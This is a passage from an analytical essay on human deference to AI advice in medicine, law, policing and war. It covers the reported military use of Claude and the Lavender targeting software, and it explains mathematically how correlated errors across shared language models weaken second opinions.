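The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It later reported that US commanders used Claude during strikes on Iran for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. These reports, which rest largely on unnamed sources, establish that the military used the model, but not what it recommended, whether anyone checked its recommendations, or whether a model error led to a death.

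The most specific account of people deferring to AI in a real war concerns an older kind of AI than language models. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the magazine, the software marked as many as 37,000 people, and officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and said its analysts had to verify each target independently.

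If the officers' account is accurate, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and the human review could not have found many of them, because checking that a person is male doesn't show whether he is a fighter. This case is much closer to real harm than a simulated crisis is, but the evidence for it is disputed testimony, and Lavender was not a language model.

### Comparing the four domains

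| | Can someone undo the mistake? | How soon does it come to light? | How hard is a check? | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice to the public | Sometimes not | Hours to years, and the adviser may never hear | Hard without an examination or test | Randomised trial with written scenarios |
| Citations in court | Usually, before judgment | Often within weeks, from the opponent or judge | Minutes, longer for a real case with a false meaning | More than 2,300 recorded cases |
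| Police intelligence | Often not, once officers have acted | Months in the Birmingham case | Minutes for a public fact, hard for a secret source | One well-documented decision |
| Military targets and crises | No, if people die | Possibly never | Often very hard under time pressure | Simulations and disputed or partial reports |

The domains with the most recorded errors may not be the most dangerous. Law has many recorded errors because opposing parties have a strong incentive to find mistakes and judges publish the results. A patient who follows a chatbot's answer and stays at home with a blood clot may never connect the answer with the outcome, and an army may classify its errors. A short public record in medicine or war is therefore weak evidence that little has gone wrong.

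Slow feedback can also lead people to overtrust a model. A lawyer learns that the model is fallible as soon as an opponent exposes a false citation. A military planner may see that a building was destroyed without learning who was inside, and could easily count a wrong answer as a success, growing more confident with experience without learning more about the model's accuracy.

Deference looks most reasonable where a model has outperformed the available person on the same kind of case, with real users, and where checking its answers would be slow or would make good answers worse. Medicine may meet these conditions first. For someone far from any doctor, the alternative is a guess or a web search, and a system that asks good questions could well do better than either. The three 2024 models tested in the Oxford trial did not. In law and in the Birmingham case, a simple check was available and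 worth doing however accurate the model was. In a nuclear crisis, nobody can measure accuracy on real cases, and a single error could outweigh any number of good recommendations, so the claims that a model performs well enough and that its errors are tolerable both lack support.

### Many decisions, one model

Each mistake described so far involved one patient, lawyer or police force. If thousands of people and organizations consult the same few models, many can make the same mistake, which researchers call correlated error.

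Second opinions show why it matters. Suppose two doctors each miss 5% of blood clots. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same clot in only 0.25% of cases. In general, if each adviser is wrong at rate e and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

e² + ρe(1 − e)

If the two doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are wrong rises to 2.6%. If the correlation is 1, as when both doctors repeat the same model's answer, the chance is 5% and the second opinion catches no errors. The patient will probably still feel safer than after seeing one doctor, because the two agree.

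Correlation between errors makes the number of mistakes vary more without changing the average. If 1,000 clinics each face one difficult case a day and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, we expect ten errors a day whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the number will nearly always be between 3 and 20. If they have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation grows from about 3 to about 32, so most days are better than average and a few are far worse. A health service that could handle ten missed clots might not be able to handle a hundred. The errors may also fall on the same kind of patient every time, such as people who forget to mention a flight.

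Switching to another company's model helps less than we might expect, as the shared mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Similar training text is a likely reason.

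A shared model also has an advantage. Its developer can fix a fault for everyone if somebody reports it, whereas 1,000 doctors with their own bad habits have to be corrected one by one. Human advice is also correlated, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. To judge how much correlation a shared model adds, we would need to know how much agreement already exists, and nobody seems to have measured that in medicine, law, policing or war.

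Harm from correlated errors is also mostly a prediction so far. The invented court cases don't demonstrate it because a database of separate mistakes can't show whether different lawyers received the same false answer. The risk is greatest where safety depends on disagreement. Courts rely on each side to find the other's errors. This works less well if both sides and the judge's staff ask the same model whether a precedent applies. In a crisis, two governments could consult models that misread the same manoeuvre as preparation for an attack. Each government would then see the other react as its own model had predicted, and take this as confirmation.

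The best protection is to check a model's answer against a source that errs for different reasons. A second chatbot might have repeated the story of the West Ham match, but the club's fixture list would have shown that no such match was played. For the traveller, an ultrasound scan of the leg is better evidence than agreement among three models.
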